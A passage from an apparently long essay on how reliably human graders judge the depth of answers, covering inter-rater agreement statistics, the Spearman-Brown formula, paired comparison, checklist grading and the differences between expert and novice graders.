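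Clearer guidelines can make raters agree more, but choosing which raters' labels to keep raises measured agreement even if the raters agree no more than before. If five people label each answer "deep" or "not deep" by tossing a coin, without reading it, at least three of the labels on each answer will match. Keeping only three matching labels per answer then gives 100% agreement and a kappa of 1.

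The effect in HelpSteer2 was certainly much smaller, because the scale had five levels and most answers started with only three raters. But the published figures combine the effects of selection and clearer guidelines, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise from 0.293 to 0.416 came from raters reading the scale in the same way.

Removing raters who disagree with the rest gets rid of careless ones, but it can also remove the one rater who is right. For example, if the other raters were scoring vocabulary, a chemist who gave the technical answer about salt a 1 would look untrustworthy.

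Wang and colleagues had good reason to filter the ratings, because noisy scores make poor training data for a reward model. The same base model scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, after training on HelpSteer2, and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer. The two datasets also contain different answers, so the difference can't all be attributed to filtering. But the final kappas measure agreement only among the ratings that survived filtering, so the first row is a better guide to how well new raters would agree on new answers.

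Haldar and Hockenmaier mention a similar jump in SummEval, a set of graded news summaries. Agreement among the experts was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 after a second round of expert grading. Someone who saw only the last figure would overestimate how well experts agree unaided.

The final filter barely improved agreement on complexity because it used only helpfulness, and complexity scores correlated weakly with helpfulness scores (0.18). Kappa for complexity rose by 0.011. It rose by 0.041 for coherence, which had a correlation of 0.50 with helpfulness, and by 0.078 for correctness, which had a correlation of 0.94.

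Complexity scores also varied less than helpfulness scores, which lowers kappa even when raters disagree by the same amount. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.70 for complexity and 1.27 for helpfulness. When two raters have the same average and spread, the average squared gap expected by chance is twice the square of the standard deviation, or 0.98 for complexity and 3.23 for helpfulness. Multiplying each by 1 minus its final kappa gives the actual average squared gap, 0.56 for complexity and 0.67 for helpfulness. The square root of that figure is the typical gap between two raters, about 0.75 points for complexity and 0.82 for helpfulness.

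This estimate is rough because it uses the spread of the published scores. If those scores are averages of three raters, individual ratings varied more, and the typical gaps become about 0.95 and 0.89. Either way, the raters differed by about the same number of points on both attributes.

This does not mean that the complexity scores are as good as the helpfulness scores. If most answers deserve a 1 or a 2 and raters typically differ by most of a point, single ratings are weak evidence of which of two answers is deeper. The calculation shows that kappa depends on the answers being graded as well as on the graders. The same raters with the same instructions would probably get a higher kappa on a batch that mixed schoolchildren's answers with experts' answers.

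A narrow spread of ratings does not always explain low agreement. The law students in the Court study also rated how thoroughly each analysis covered each step, from 1 to 5. Two students' ratings were within a point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was 0.09, which Raina and colleagues again attribute to ratings clustering near the top. Yet the standard deviation of those ratings was between 0.79 and 1.08, depending on how the researchers had prompted the model. That is no smaller than the standard deviation of complexity ratings in HelpSteer2, where kappa was 0.29 even before the improvements. The students probably had different ideas of thoroughness.

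### Essays, trained coders and peer review

Diederich, French and Carlton had already found agreement of about 0.3 in 1961. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, they had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They had nine grades to choose from and no common standard, because the researchers wanted to see how educated people grade when left to their own judgment. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31.

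The study is better known for finding that 94% of the 300 papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and that none received fewer than five. This range overstates how much readers typically disagree, because with 53 readers per paper, a few eccentric ones are enough to spread a paper's grades across most of the scale. The correlation is a better guide to how far two ordinary readers would differ.

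Diederich and colleagues then looked for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together, and found five "schools of thought". One cared mainly about ideas, and the others about organisation, wording, mechanics such as spelling, or the personal flavour of the writing. Two readers from different schools could therefore each grade consistently and still disagree about the same paper. But the schools did not explain more than half of the variation in grades, which was random or peculiar to a single reader.

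Graders can agree much more closely after training. Coders of integrative complexity, the 1-to-7 scale for how far a text distinguishes and connects different views, must match an expert before their scores count. *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) requires 85% agreement or a correlation of 0.85, which coders usually reach after a workshop of up to two weeks. The University of British Columbia's *Integrative Complexity Training READ ME!* (2005) describes how coders can train themselves. They score sets of deliberately awkward paragraphs, check their scores against the answers and read explanations of the early sets. Then they take a test alone, and can take a second if they fail.

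The 0.85 correlation is an entry requirement, so people who never reach it don't appear in the studies. The alternative, 85% agreement, is easier to meet than it looks. Suedfeld and colleagues note that in most studies using one common writing test, the majority of scores fell between 1 and 2, so coders who gave nearly every paragraph a 1 would often agree by chance. The correlation is the stricter requirement, and it is far above what untrained essay readers achieve.

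Style alone doesn't seem to explain the coders' agreement. Suedfeld and colleagues report that scores rise with word count, sentence length and the use of long words, but that these account for only a small part of the variation. The coders also have the advantage of narrow rules about what to look for in a paragraph, whereas HelpSteer2's raters had to decide how much expertise an answer required, with much less training.

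Peer reviewers are experts but usually have no common training in how to score. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34 when true agreement was allowed to vary between studies, and 0.23 when it was assumed to be the same in all of them, which gives large studies more weight. The 0.34 average is the better summary because agreement varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

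The average kappa in studies that reported it was 0.17. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance agreement that reviewers achieve. If chance alone gives 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.17 means that reviewers agree on 58.5% of manuscripts. Bornmann and colleagues make the common mistake of reading 0.17 as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would predict.

Even 0.34 may be too high, because studies with more manuscripts found less agreement. The team estimates that going from 100 manuscripts to 500 lowers the expected reliability from 0.40 to 0.34. They suspect that small studies are published mostly when agreement is high. Agreement didn't differ detectably between disciplines, including between the natural and social sciences.

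Some researchers defend low agreement. John Bailar argued that reviewers who agree too much are redundant, and that an editor should pick people who notice different things. This makes sense for publication decisions, where a statistician may reject a paper whose subject matter excites a specialist, and the editor learns something from both. The defence is weaker for a depth score, because the graders are supposed to be judging one quality. If they are judging different qualities, the project should collect a separate score for each.

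### How many graders to average

The usual remedy for unreliable graders is to average several of them. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the formula for its effect in 1910. If r is the reliability of one grader and n is the number of graders,

reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula treats each score as the sum of a part that all graders share and an error specific to each grader. If r is 0.30, the shared part makes up 30% of the variation and individual error the other 70%. Averaging the scores of n graders leaves the shared part unchanged but divides the variation from error by n, because the errors are independent and high ones tend to cancel low ones. With ten graders, that variation falls from 0.70 to 0.07, and the reliability is 0.30 ÷ 0.37, or 0.81. Nine graders would fall just short of 0.80. If r is 0.43, six graders are enough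 to reach 0.80.

The next table applies the formula to the figures above.

| Graders and task | Reliability of one grader | Graders needed for 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Journal reviewers, lower estimate | 0.23 | 14 |
| HelpSteer2 complexity, at first | 0.29 | 10 |
| Essay readers in 1961 | 0.31 | 9 |
| Journal reviewers, higher estimate | 0.34 | 8 |
| HelpSteer2 complexity, after the final filter | 0.43 | 6 |
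| Integrative-complexity coders who just qualify | 0.85 | 1 |

The rows use different coefficients and different batches, so small differences between them mean little. The estimate of six graders for filtered HelpSteer2 scores is also optimistic, because HelpSteer2 reached a kappa of 0.43 partly by discarding many annotations. A project that hired six new raters and kept all their annotations should expect agreement closer to that in the first HelpSteer2 row. HelpSteer2 kept three raters per answer. By the formula, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.69 at the final kappa and 0.55 at the first one.

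More reliable graders can save money because fewer are needed. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial by Herbert Marsh, Upali Jayasinghe and Nigel Bond in which a few experts each read every grant proposal in their subfield. With an average of 4.3 readers per proposal, the ratings of the applicants had a reliability of 0.88. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that implies about 0.63 for a single reader, nearly twice the higher figure for journal reviewers. Reading every proposal may have helped, since each reader could compare all the applicants. But the experts were rating the applicants themselves, and readers who all know an applicant's reputation can easily agree without judging the proposal.

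Reputation is one error that graders share. The formula can't separate such errors from the quality graders are supposed to measure, because "the shared part" includes everything that moves all their scores in the same direction. Suppose half of the shared 0.30 is depth and the other half is an unrelated, common liking for technical vocabulary. The scores then consist of 0.15 depth, 0.15 vocabulary and 0.70 individual error.

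One grader's scores have a correlation of 0.39 with true depth (the square root of 0.15). Averaging ten graders raises the correlation to 0.64. Averaging a million would remove practically all the individual error and bring the reliability close to 1, but the correlation would rise only to 0.71, because half of the variation in the averaged scores would still come from the graders' shared preference for technical words.

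Choosing similar graders makes this worse. If a project hired only readers from the 1961 school that cared about wording, they would agree more than a mixed group would, and the formula would give a smaller number of graders. Their average would be a reliable measure of wording. Mixing the schools turns part of that shared preference into differences between graders, which averaging can reduce, but a preference that every school has would remain.

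## Choosing between ratings, paired comparisons and checklists

Besides hiring more graders, a project can change what each grader does. In a rating, the grader reads one answer and gives it a number. In a paired comparison, the grader reads two answers and says which is deeper, and a statistical model uses many such choices to place the answers on a scale. In checklist grading, the grader marks which points on a list an answer contains. The method affects cost, how closely graders agree, and whether the scores still measure depth.

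### Ratings

Ratings take the least work because each grader reads each answer once. New answers can also be added at any time. But the reliability of a single rating was only about 0.3, both for HelpSteer2's complexity scores before filtering and for essay readers in 1961.

In *Human Judgment* (2004), the psychologist Donald Laming doubted that examiners can score qualities such as "clarity of thought" reliably. He argued that people have no internal scale for such qualities and can only compare one thing with another, often with whatever they judged last. An average essay may then look good because it follows three poor ones. The same limit appears with much simpler material. George Miller's 1956 review of experiments on perception reported that listeners who heard one tone at a time could reliably identify only about six pitches, although people can hear far smaller differences between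 two tones.

Laming's doubt seems too strong for narrowly defined qualities, since trained coders of integrative complexity agree closely. It's more convincing for a scale labelled only "shallow" at one end and "deep" at the other. If he is right, example answers help because they give every grader the same answers to compare with.

Scale length made little difference to how closely human and model graders agreed in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation between the students' average score for each item and the models' average was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. The average gap between students and models was 11% or 12% of the scale's range on all three.

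This is only weak support for scoring depth from 0 to 5. The items came from six benchmarks on topics such as toxicity, moral choices and sentence similarity, none of them about depth. The closest was MT-Bench, the set of chatbot answers, where 0 to 10 did best (0.570, against 0.517 for 0 to 5 and 0.470 for 0 to 100). Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so that difference could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also allowed fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the shortest scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers and not how many levels graders can tell apart.

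A scale from 0 to 5 is still a sensible default because someone has to write a description and find an example answer for each level, which is feasible for six levels but not for the 101 levels of a 0-to-100 scale.

### Paired comparison

A strict grader and a lenient one may give the same answer a 2 and a 4. If they have to pick the deeper of two answers, their strictness no longer matters.

Louis Thurstone showed in 1927 how to build a scale from paired comparisons. He assumed that people's perception of how much of a quality an object has varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. If two answers are close in depth, this variation often reverses their order and graders disagree, but if the answers are far apart, nearly all graders pick the same one. The share of graders who choose an answer therefore indicates how far apart the two are.

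Most projects now use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, explain how to apply it. If answers A and B have scores a and b,

probability that A beats B = e^(a − b) ÷ (1 + e^(a − b))

The scores are in logits. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of one logit, the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of two, it wins 88%.

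Suppose 73 of 100 graders prefer the plain answer about salt to the technical one. When the plain answer is extended to say that sugar would also work, 73 of 100 prefer the longer version to the original. Each gap is about one logit, so we can predict, without a direct comparison, that the sugar version would beat the technical answer 88% of the time. If graders do compare the two and the sugar version wins only 60% of the time, they aren't all using one scale. Perhaps some reward explanation and others vocabulary.

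A computer finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Jones and Davies give a common guideline of ten comparisons per answer, so a hundred answers need about 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the 4,950 possible pairs.

In the best-known test on something close to depth, Bisson, Gilmore and colleagues (2016, *Measuring Conceptual Understanding Using Comparative Judgement*) set out to measure students' grasp of mathematical concepts and principles rather than their skill at carrying out procedures. They gave chemical engineering students in England 20 minutes to explain what a derivative is to someone who had never met one. Thirty mathematics PhD students then each made 42 paired comparisons among 40 of the answers. To check reliability, Bisson and colleagues split the judges at random into two groups of 15, calculated scores for the answers from each group's comparisons and correlated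 the two sets of scores. Over 20 splits, the average correlation was 0.87.

That is the reliability of 15 judges together. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards gives about 0.31 for one judge, the same as for an essay reader in 1961. A low figure is unsurprising because each judge saw each answer only about twice, but it means the high reliability came largely from the number of judges. Nobody rated the same answers on an ordinary scale, so the experiment can't show whether ratings from 15 mathematicians would have done as well.

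The evidence that the scale measured understanding is mixed. Its correlation with ten items from a standard test of calculus concepts was only 0.09. Bisson and colleagues blame the test, because students' results were barely consistent across its items. But the usual correction for this inconsistency raises the correlation only to about 0.15. With 40 students, the true value could be much higher, or zero. The scale correlated more strongly with the students' school mathematics grades (0.44) and their marks on the university course (0.37). In a smaller experiment on explanations of p-values, with 20 students, the correlation with a standard test was 0.46.

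The time needed for paired comparisons depends on the length of the answers. The judges in the p-value experiment made about 45 comparisons in an hour, on explanations of up to a page. At that speed, 1,000 comparisons take 22 hours. The website carried one answer over from each comparison to the next, so judges had only one new answer to read each time. With this method, 1,000 comparisons require about as much reading as ten graders each rating 100 answers once. A report of 5,000 words takes 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so 1,000 comparisons of such reports would take over 300 hours even with one report carried over, and graders would have to remember the earlier report in some detail.

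The main objection to paired comparison is that a grader only clicks "left" or "right", so nobody can tell whether understanding or neat notation decided the choice. Bisson and colleagues consider this hidden criterion a strength. They argue that experts can recognise understanding but can't write it down completely, so rubrics "capture the letter of a concept but risk losing the spirit". They also gave ten of their judges notes on what a good answer should contain, and the scale from these judges still correlated at 0.80 and 0.85 with the scales from two groups without notes. In their view, one mathematician may favour formal notation and another diagrams, but these biases cancel out across many judges.

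Biases that all the judges share don't cancel, however, so a project that uses paired comparison should check afterwards what the scores reflect. Jones and Davies suggest asking judges for a short comment on each choice, or coding the answers for particular features and testing which features predict the scores. They cite a later calculus experiment in which students' mathematics grades predicted their scores and their English grades did not, which is some evidence that the judges weren't just rewarding good writing. A project can also give the same pairs to people who lack the expertise, as Ian Jones and Lara Alcock did by using experts, students and novices as judges.

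A more technical problem is that when software chooses the pairs, early luck can look like a real difference between answers. Adaptive algorithms save work by pairing answers whose scores so far are similar, because close comparisons are the most informative. By the formula for the standard error, a comparison between equals contributes three times as much information as one that the stronger answer wins 91% of the time. But early scores depend heavily on luck. An answer that happens to win its first few comparisons is then paired with other high scorers, and seldom with the ordinary answers that might have beaten it, so its score stays too high.

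The most widely reported reliability figure for paired comparison, scale separation reliability, is the share of variation in the scores that remains after subtracting their estimated error. Adaptive pairing can inflate this figure by spreading the scores further apart than the real differences between answers justify. Jones and Davies advise pairing answers at random and, where the budget allows, comparing the scales produced by separate groups of graders.

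Finally, paired comparisons produce relative scores, so the best answer in a shallow batch can score as high as the best answer in a brilliant one. To compare batches, the project has to include some already scored answers from an earlier batch in the new one.

### Checklists

A checklist makes the grading criterion explicit. *DRBench Pro*, the benchmark that had experts rate 72 research reports, also has a checklist of about 300 items for each research question. To build one, a language model starts from a Wikipedia article and follows links up to three steps away. Each link becomes an item, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two linked articles. For a question about "roguelike" video games, one chain of items goes from the game *Rogue*, the genre's namesake, to the rule that a dead character stays dead, and then to the players who copied their save files to get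 round that rule.

Annotators with PhD-level training checked 12 reports against their checklists, making 3,695 judgements, with two people working independently on each. They marked every item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and their kappa was 0.841. Experts who judge whole reports agree much less. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues collected 5,651 comparisons between two reports on the same question, with three experts choosing the one they preferred overall. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Chance would give about 50%, so Fleiss' kappa was 0.428.

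The comparison isn't quite fair. Lv and colleagues removed weak reports and kept only the best two for each question, so their experts had to choose between reports of similar quality. The experts also weighed usefulness, coherence and completeness, and weren't asked specifically about depth. A better comparison for 0.841 would be the agreement among the experts who rated depth for *DRBench Pro*, but *DRBench Pro* doesn't report it.

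Even in a fair comparison, the checklist might produce higher agreement only because it measures coverage, which is easier to see than depth. The annotators marked an item as satisfied if the report stated the point or clearly paraphrased it, and they were told not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. They did not have to decide whether the writer understood the point.

The benchmark's depth score rewards reports for following chains of links away from the starting article. A link gets a quarter of its score for being present and three quarters from what follows it. If the link is missing, the credit for what follows shrinks by a quarter. In a chain of three links, a report that covers only the first and last scores 0.67, while one that covers only the first two scores 0.44. A report therefore scores higher for mentioning a remote fact without the step that connects it than for including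 that step but not the remote fact.

The structure does bring the score closer to the experts' judgments. When the developers ranked the six reports on each question by this score, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the experts' depth ratings. Counting only the items at the far end of the chains gave 0.58. But someone who understands a subject usually also mentions more of it, so coverage can correlate with depth without measuring it. That correlation would weaken if developers trained a system to satisfy the checklist, because the system could learn to collect facts.

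Checklist items don't have to be about coverage. The value-iteration guidance in *DEER* required a proof, and an item for the salt question could require a reason why sugar would also work. A writer can't meet such items just by mentioning the right topics, though a proof or explanation copied from a source would still pass. Graders need more expertise to check whether the proof is valid or the reason is true, and they will probably agree less often than graders looking for a fact about *Rogue*.

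A checklist can also include things that a good answer doesn't need. One item in the roguelike checklist requires an explanation of how preset seed numbers can generate large game worlds. The benchmark's developers call this an optional extension of the topic, but a report that omits it still loses credit.

Writing checklist items for each question seems to be worth the effort. Lv and colleagues tested how often different methods picked the report that most experts had preferred. A general list for all questions was right 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Lists that GPT-5 wrote for each question reached 60.8%, but GPT-5 reached 60.3% by scoring each report without a list. The best result, 65.7%, came from a smaller model trained to write lists that reproduce the experts' choices. Most of the gain over plain scoring thus came from learning what experts prefer. These experts had chosen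 the better report overall, so the equivalent for a depth checklist would be training on experts' choices of the deeper report.

Once a checklist exists, applying it by machine is cheap. For *DRBench Pro*, building the checklist cost about $11 per question in model calls, and applying it cost 27 cents per report. A person spending 20 seconds on each of 300 items would need an hour and 40 minutes per report.

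Scoring an answer sentence by sentence also makes grading more specific. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians grade 300 answers that doctors and language models had written to patients' questions. Each physician rated half of their answers as a whole and half by sentence, with up to six sentences per answer. Agreement (kappa) on correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 for sentences, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32.

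Bologna and colleagues suggest that a grader can often check a fact within one sentence but needs the rest of the answer to judge relevance. Depth seems more like relevance. The last sentence of the plain salt answer explains the melting only to someone who has read the two before it. A grader who scored the three sentences separately would see three simple statements.

The agreement figures call for some caution because the study used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would spread ratings evenly over the scale. Like Gwet's coefficient, it therefore stays high when ratings are lopsided. For both correctness and relevance, the method with the higher kappa also had average ratings closer to the top of the scale, which may explain part of the difference in agreement.

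Sentence-level grading seemed to treat short answers more fairly. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and their average correctness score rose from 0.78 out of 1 when physicians graded whole answers to 0.99 when they graded sentences. Sentence-level grading took longer, 460 seconds per answer instead of 239. Grading only three sentences instead of six brought the time back down and gave similar scores, with a correlation above 0.8 between the two.

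### Matching the procedure to the job

Projects can also combine procedures. Jones and Davies describe one in which researchers used paired comparison to rank sample pieces of writing, and teachers then graded new work by matching it to those samples. This limits the time-consuming comparisons to a small set of samples, and most of the work is graded by rating. A checklist also works well with a separate depth rating, because graders can use the rating to credit an idea that the checklist omits.

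| Job | Procedure | Main precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank up to a few hundred short answers to one question | Paired comparison with ten or more graders | Pair answers at random and collect reasons for some of the choices |
| Score thousands of answers on many subjects | Ratings from 0 to 5 | Give an example answer for each level and average several graders |
| Compare long reports on a subject that an expert knows well | Checklist for the question, plus a separate depth rating | Include items that require reasoning, and graders who can check them |
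| Find factual errors in long answers | Sentence-by-sentence grading | Don't add up the sentence scores and call the total depth |
| Follow changes in depth over several years | Ratings against examples that experts have ranked by paired comparison | Keep the old examples and add deeper ones when answers reach the top |

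## Choosing human graders and their level of expertise

All of these procedures depend on graders who can tell a deep answer from one that only looks deep. Yet people with no training in a subject can produce scores that seem reliable and roughly match those of experts. *Peer assessment without assessment criteria* (Jones and Alcock, 2014) reports this result for nine social scientists who judged answers about calculus.

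### Judges who had never studied calculus

Jones and Alcock gave first-year mathematics students 15 minutes and one side of paper to describe a function of two variables:

f(x, y) = 0 if x < 0; x² if x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0; −x if x ≥ 0 and y < 0

The students had to discuss a function's limits, continuity and partial derivatives and justify their answers. Someone who understands continuity will notice that the function jumps along the positive x-axis, from x² on one side to −x on the other.

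Three kinds of judge then compared 168 of the scripts in pairs and chose the script in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding. They were mathematicians (lecturers and postgraduates), 193 of the students themselves, and nine social science PhD students who had never taken a calculus course. None of the judges received marking criteria. Jones and Alcock split the mathematicians and the students into two panels each, kept the social scientists as one panel, and used 1,217 comparisons from each panel.

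| Judges | Scale separation reliability | Correlation between the two panels | Correlation with the mathematicians' scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematicians | 0.93 and 0.89 | 0.86 | – |
| Students | 0.73 and 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Social scientists | 0.97 | – | 0.64 |

The social scientists, who knew no calculus, were the only panel that couldn't follow the answers, yet they had the highest scale separation reliability. A project that chose its graders by this figure would have picked them. Their high reliability may be partly because the software paired scripts adaptively, which can inflate the figure, and because each social scientist made about 135 comparisons while each student made about 12.

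The correlation of 0.64 with the mathematicians is harder to dismiss. In interviews, the social scientists cited only presentation as the reason for their choices. One preferred a script for its order and clear diagrams, but admitted to not really understanding the maths. A mathematician, by contrast, marked a script down for claiming that the function was continuous everywhere.

Jones and Alcock suspected that better scripts also tended to be longer. The size of each scanned file, a crude measure of length, had a correlation of 0.45 with both the mathematicians' and the social scientists' scores. If length were all the two sets of scores had in common, the correlation between them would be only about 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.20, which is too low to explain the agreement between the groups. The social scientists must have picked up other visible signs of a good script, such as layout and diagrams,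 or signs of length that file size misses.

These signs work only as long as the students who understand most also write the fullest and tidiest answers, and anyone with a language model can now produce a tidy answer. A panel of novices that graded handwritten scripts well could therefore do much worse on model-written answers, and its reliability figures would not show the decline.

The students were better judges than the social scientists. One of those interviewed liked the layout of one script but thought the content of the other was more accurate. Some students still doubted their classmates. One complained that at least half the scripts they read called the function continuous everywhere, so the people who had written them would probably mark a correct answer wrong. More student judges would not help if most of them shared the misconception. Students also had an obvious conflict of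 interest. The software accidentally showed students their own script 29 times, and they preferred it every time. (Jones and Alcock removed these comparisons.)

### Later studies from Loughborough

In *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) later repeated the comparison with most of the visual clues removed. They asked 130 undergraduates and 45 research mathematicians to explain in 40 words or less what mathematicians mean by proof. They then typeset all the answers in the same format so that handwriting and layout could not influence the graders. Twenty-nine mathematicians and ten people who had not studied mathematics past the age of 16 compared pairs of answers.

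This time the non-experts agreed with one another much less than the mathematicians did. When Davies and colleagues repeatedly split each panel in half at random, the typical correlation between the halves was 0.68 for the mathematicians and 0.39 for the non-experts. The correlation between the two full panels was 0.54. Davies and colleagues take this as evidence that the mathematicians were judging mathematical content and not just prose quality.

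The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because random error in the non-experts' scores also lowers the correlation. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the full panels had reliabilities of about 0.81 and 0.56. The standard correction for random error divides the correlation of 0.54 by the square root of the product of these reliabilities, which gives about 0.80. So a much larger panel of non-experts might have ranked the answers in nearly the same order as the mathematicians.

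A reader with no mathematics can tell from the wording of the answers which writers are more practised. The mathematicians' favourite began "a logically coherent argument establishing the truth of an assertion", while an undergraduate wrote that proof means showing something to be true by using things already proved to show the new thing you are trying to prove. Research mathematicians wrote a quarter of the answers, so the better-written answers were probably again the ones with better mathematics.

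Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, describe the non-experts' judgements in both studies as unreliable. That is true of the proof study, but in the calculus study the non-experts had the most consistent scores. The evidence better supports their other conclusion, that students who judge each other's work usually fall between non-experts and experts in both reliability and closeness to the experts' scores.

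Students may be good enough graders in some cases. In *Peer assessment of mathematical understanding using comparative judgement*, Jones and Sirl (2017) had 132 calculus students judge their classmates' scripts, and found a correlation of 0.80 between the results from random halves of the panel. In a survey, the students rated accuracy as the strongest influence on their choices (3.42 out of 4) and the quantity of ink as one of the weakest (1.62). But people don't always know what sways them, and these students had no answer key. One wrote that they had mostly compared the scripts with their own answer.

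Students also did well when the material was unlikely to contain errors. In *Do mathematicians and undergraduates agree about explanation quality?*, Evans, Mejía‑Ramos and Inglis (2022) collected 320 comparisons from 16 mathematicians and 320 from 32 undergraduates, and the two groups largely agreed. All ten explanations came from mathematicians, so the undergraduates probably had few serious mistakes to catch. Model-written answers are harder to grade because a fluent answer may rest on a false mechanism.

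### Why novices rely on appearance

Novices use surface features partly because they can't recognize much else. In *Categorization and representation of physics problems by experts and novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates to group 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as springs or inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects were different.

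A grader also has to recognize when different cases share a principle. A chemist sees that salt on an icy road and antifreeze in a car's radiator work the same way, because each dissolves in water and lowers its freezing point. A grader who doesn't see this connection can't give an answer credit for using it, and is left to judge by features anyone can see, like diagrams, equations and unfamiliar words.

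Chi's undergraduates had already taken a mechanics course, so they were not complete beginners. The experiment was small, and sorting problems isn't the same as grading answers. But the results suggest that one course may not be enough to make someone a near-expert grader, even if the course teaches all the facts.

Novices may also not realise that they are grading badly. In *Unskilled and unaware of it*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave people tests of humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but guessed that they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that doing well takes the same skills as recognising good work, so people who lack those skills make mistakes without noticing.

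Critics have a simpler explanation for the gap, which is that people give similar estimates of their standing whatever their ability. According to Scientific American, the best performers guessed that they had beaten 68% of the others, and the worst guessed 62%. If everyone guessed 65%, people in the bottom quarter, who on average beat 12.5% of the others, would overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, while people in the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 22.5 points. The pattern would then appear even if weak performers were no worse than strong ones at judging themselves. Luck can widen the gap, since some people land in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, and their guesses reflect their usual performance.

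Kruger and Dunning's grading experiment matters more for choosing graders than their better-known self-rating results. They invited the top and bottom quarters of the grammar group back to grade five tests that other people had taken. The average correlation between a grader's marks and the true scores was 0.66 for the top quarter and 0.37 for the bottom. The criticisms of the self-ratings don't apply here, because the graders weren't comparing themselves with anyone. Luck on the original test would have made the two groups more alike in skill and so reduced the difference. The evidence is still thin, with 36 graders marking five tests each, and grammar questions have right answers, unlike questions about depth.

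The statistical objection strengthens the case for testing graders. If people at every skill level rate themselves roughly the same, a grader's confidence is weak evidence of their competence.

### Who is impressed by irrelevant technical content

Adding something technical but useless to a text is a direct way to find out which graders rely on appearance. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. To one abstract he added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. People tended to rate the research more highly when its abstract included the equation, but Eriksson didn't find this among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

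The people who were not swayed by the meaningless equation worked in fields further from the papers' subjects than the people who were. A sociologist can judge the quality of a sociology paper better than an engineer can, but the engineer is more likely to notice that an equation in it is meaningless. Graders therefore need to understand whatever the argument depends on, which may not be the subject named in the title. If an answer about the economics of road salt depends on a statistical model, at least one grader should understand statistics.

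In *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues ran the original version of Väth and colleagues' experiment on irrelevant neuroscience, comparing raters with different levels of training in the field. The raters were 81 adults with no neuroscience training, 22 students on an introductory course in cognitive neuroscience, and 48 experts. On average, all three groups preferred good explanations to circular ones. But adding a statement about the brain raised the untrained adults' ratings of circular explanations from well below the midpoint of the scale to slightly above it.

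The students were also swayed by the useless neuroscience, even after a semester of instruction. The experts were not, and they even rated good explanations lower when these included it, perhaps because they could tell that it added nothing. Like Chi's physics undergraduates, the students had learned some of a field's vocabulary but did not yet judge as its experts did. Such people are risky graders because they can recognise a technical term without being able to tell whether it adds anything to the answer.

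Later experiments have also found this effect in people without expertise. In *Superfluous neuroscience information makes explanations of psychological phenomena more appealing* (2015), Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues ran four experiments with 385 college students. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and circular explanations, and adding brain scan images made no further difference. All the participants were students, so the experiments don't test whether experts resist the effect. The added neuroscience also made the explanations longer, which can itself affect ratings.

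Inexperienced graders may also be more generous. In *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026) asked 687 academics and 113 psychology students to rate the quality of a study of test anxiety from its abstract. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students gave it an average of 4.42 and the academics 3.75.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because all the students believed the abstract came from a master's thesis, while half of the academics believed it came from an article submitted to a journal. Academics who thought it came from a thesis gave it 3.96, so the like-for-like gap is 0.46. Those who thought it came from an article gave it 3.55, so the label alone made nearly as much difference. The team also recruited far fewer students than planned, mostly through social media, and treats all comparisons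 with them as exploratory. The students' generosity would matter mainly if a project mixed their scores with academics' scores.

More worryingly, almost no one in either group mentioned a statistical error. About half of the participants saw an abstract in which a reported p-value didn't match the test result next to it. But when Augusteijn and colleagues asked all 800 participants to name the three things that had most influenced their rating, only three people identified the error. Some may have noticed it and not thought it worth mentioning, but it had no detectable effect on the ratings either. Yet participants rated the importance of error-free statistics at about 6 out of 7 on average. Because graders can sincerely hold a standard and still fail to apply it, asking about their standards can't replace watching them grade.

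### Experts who disagree

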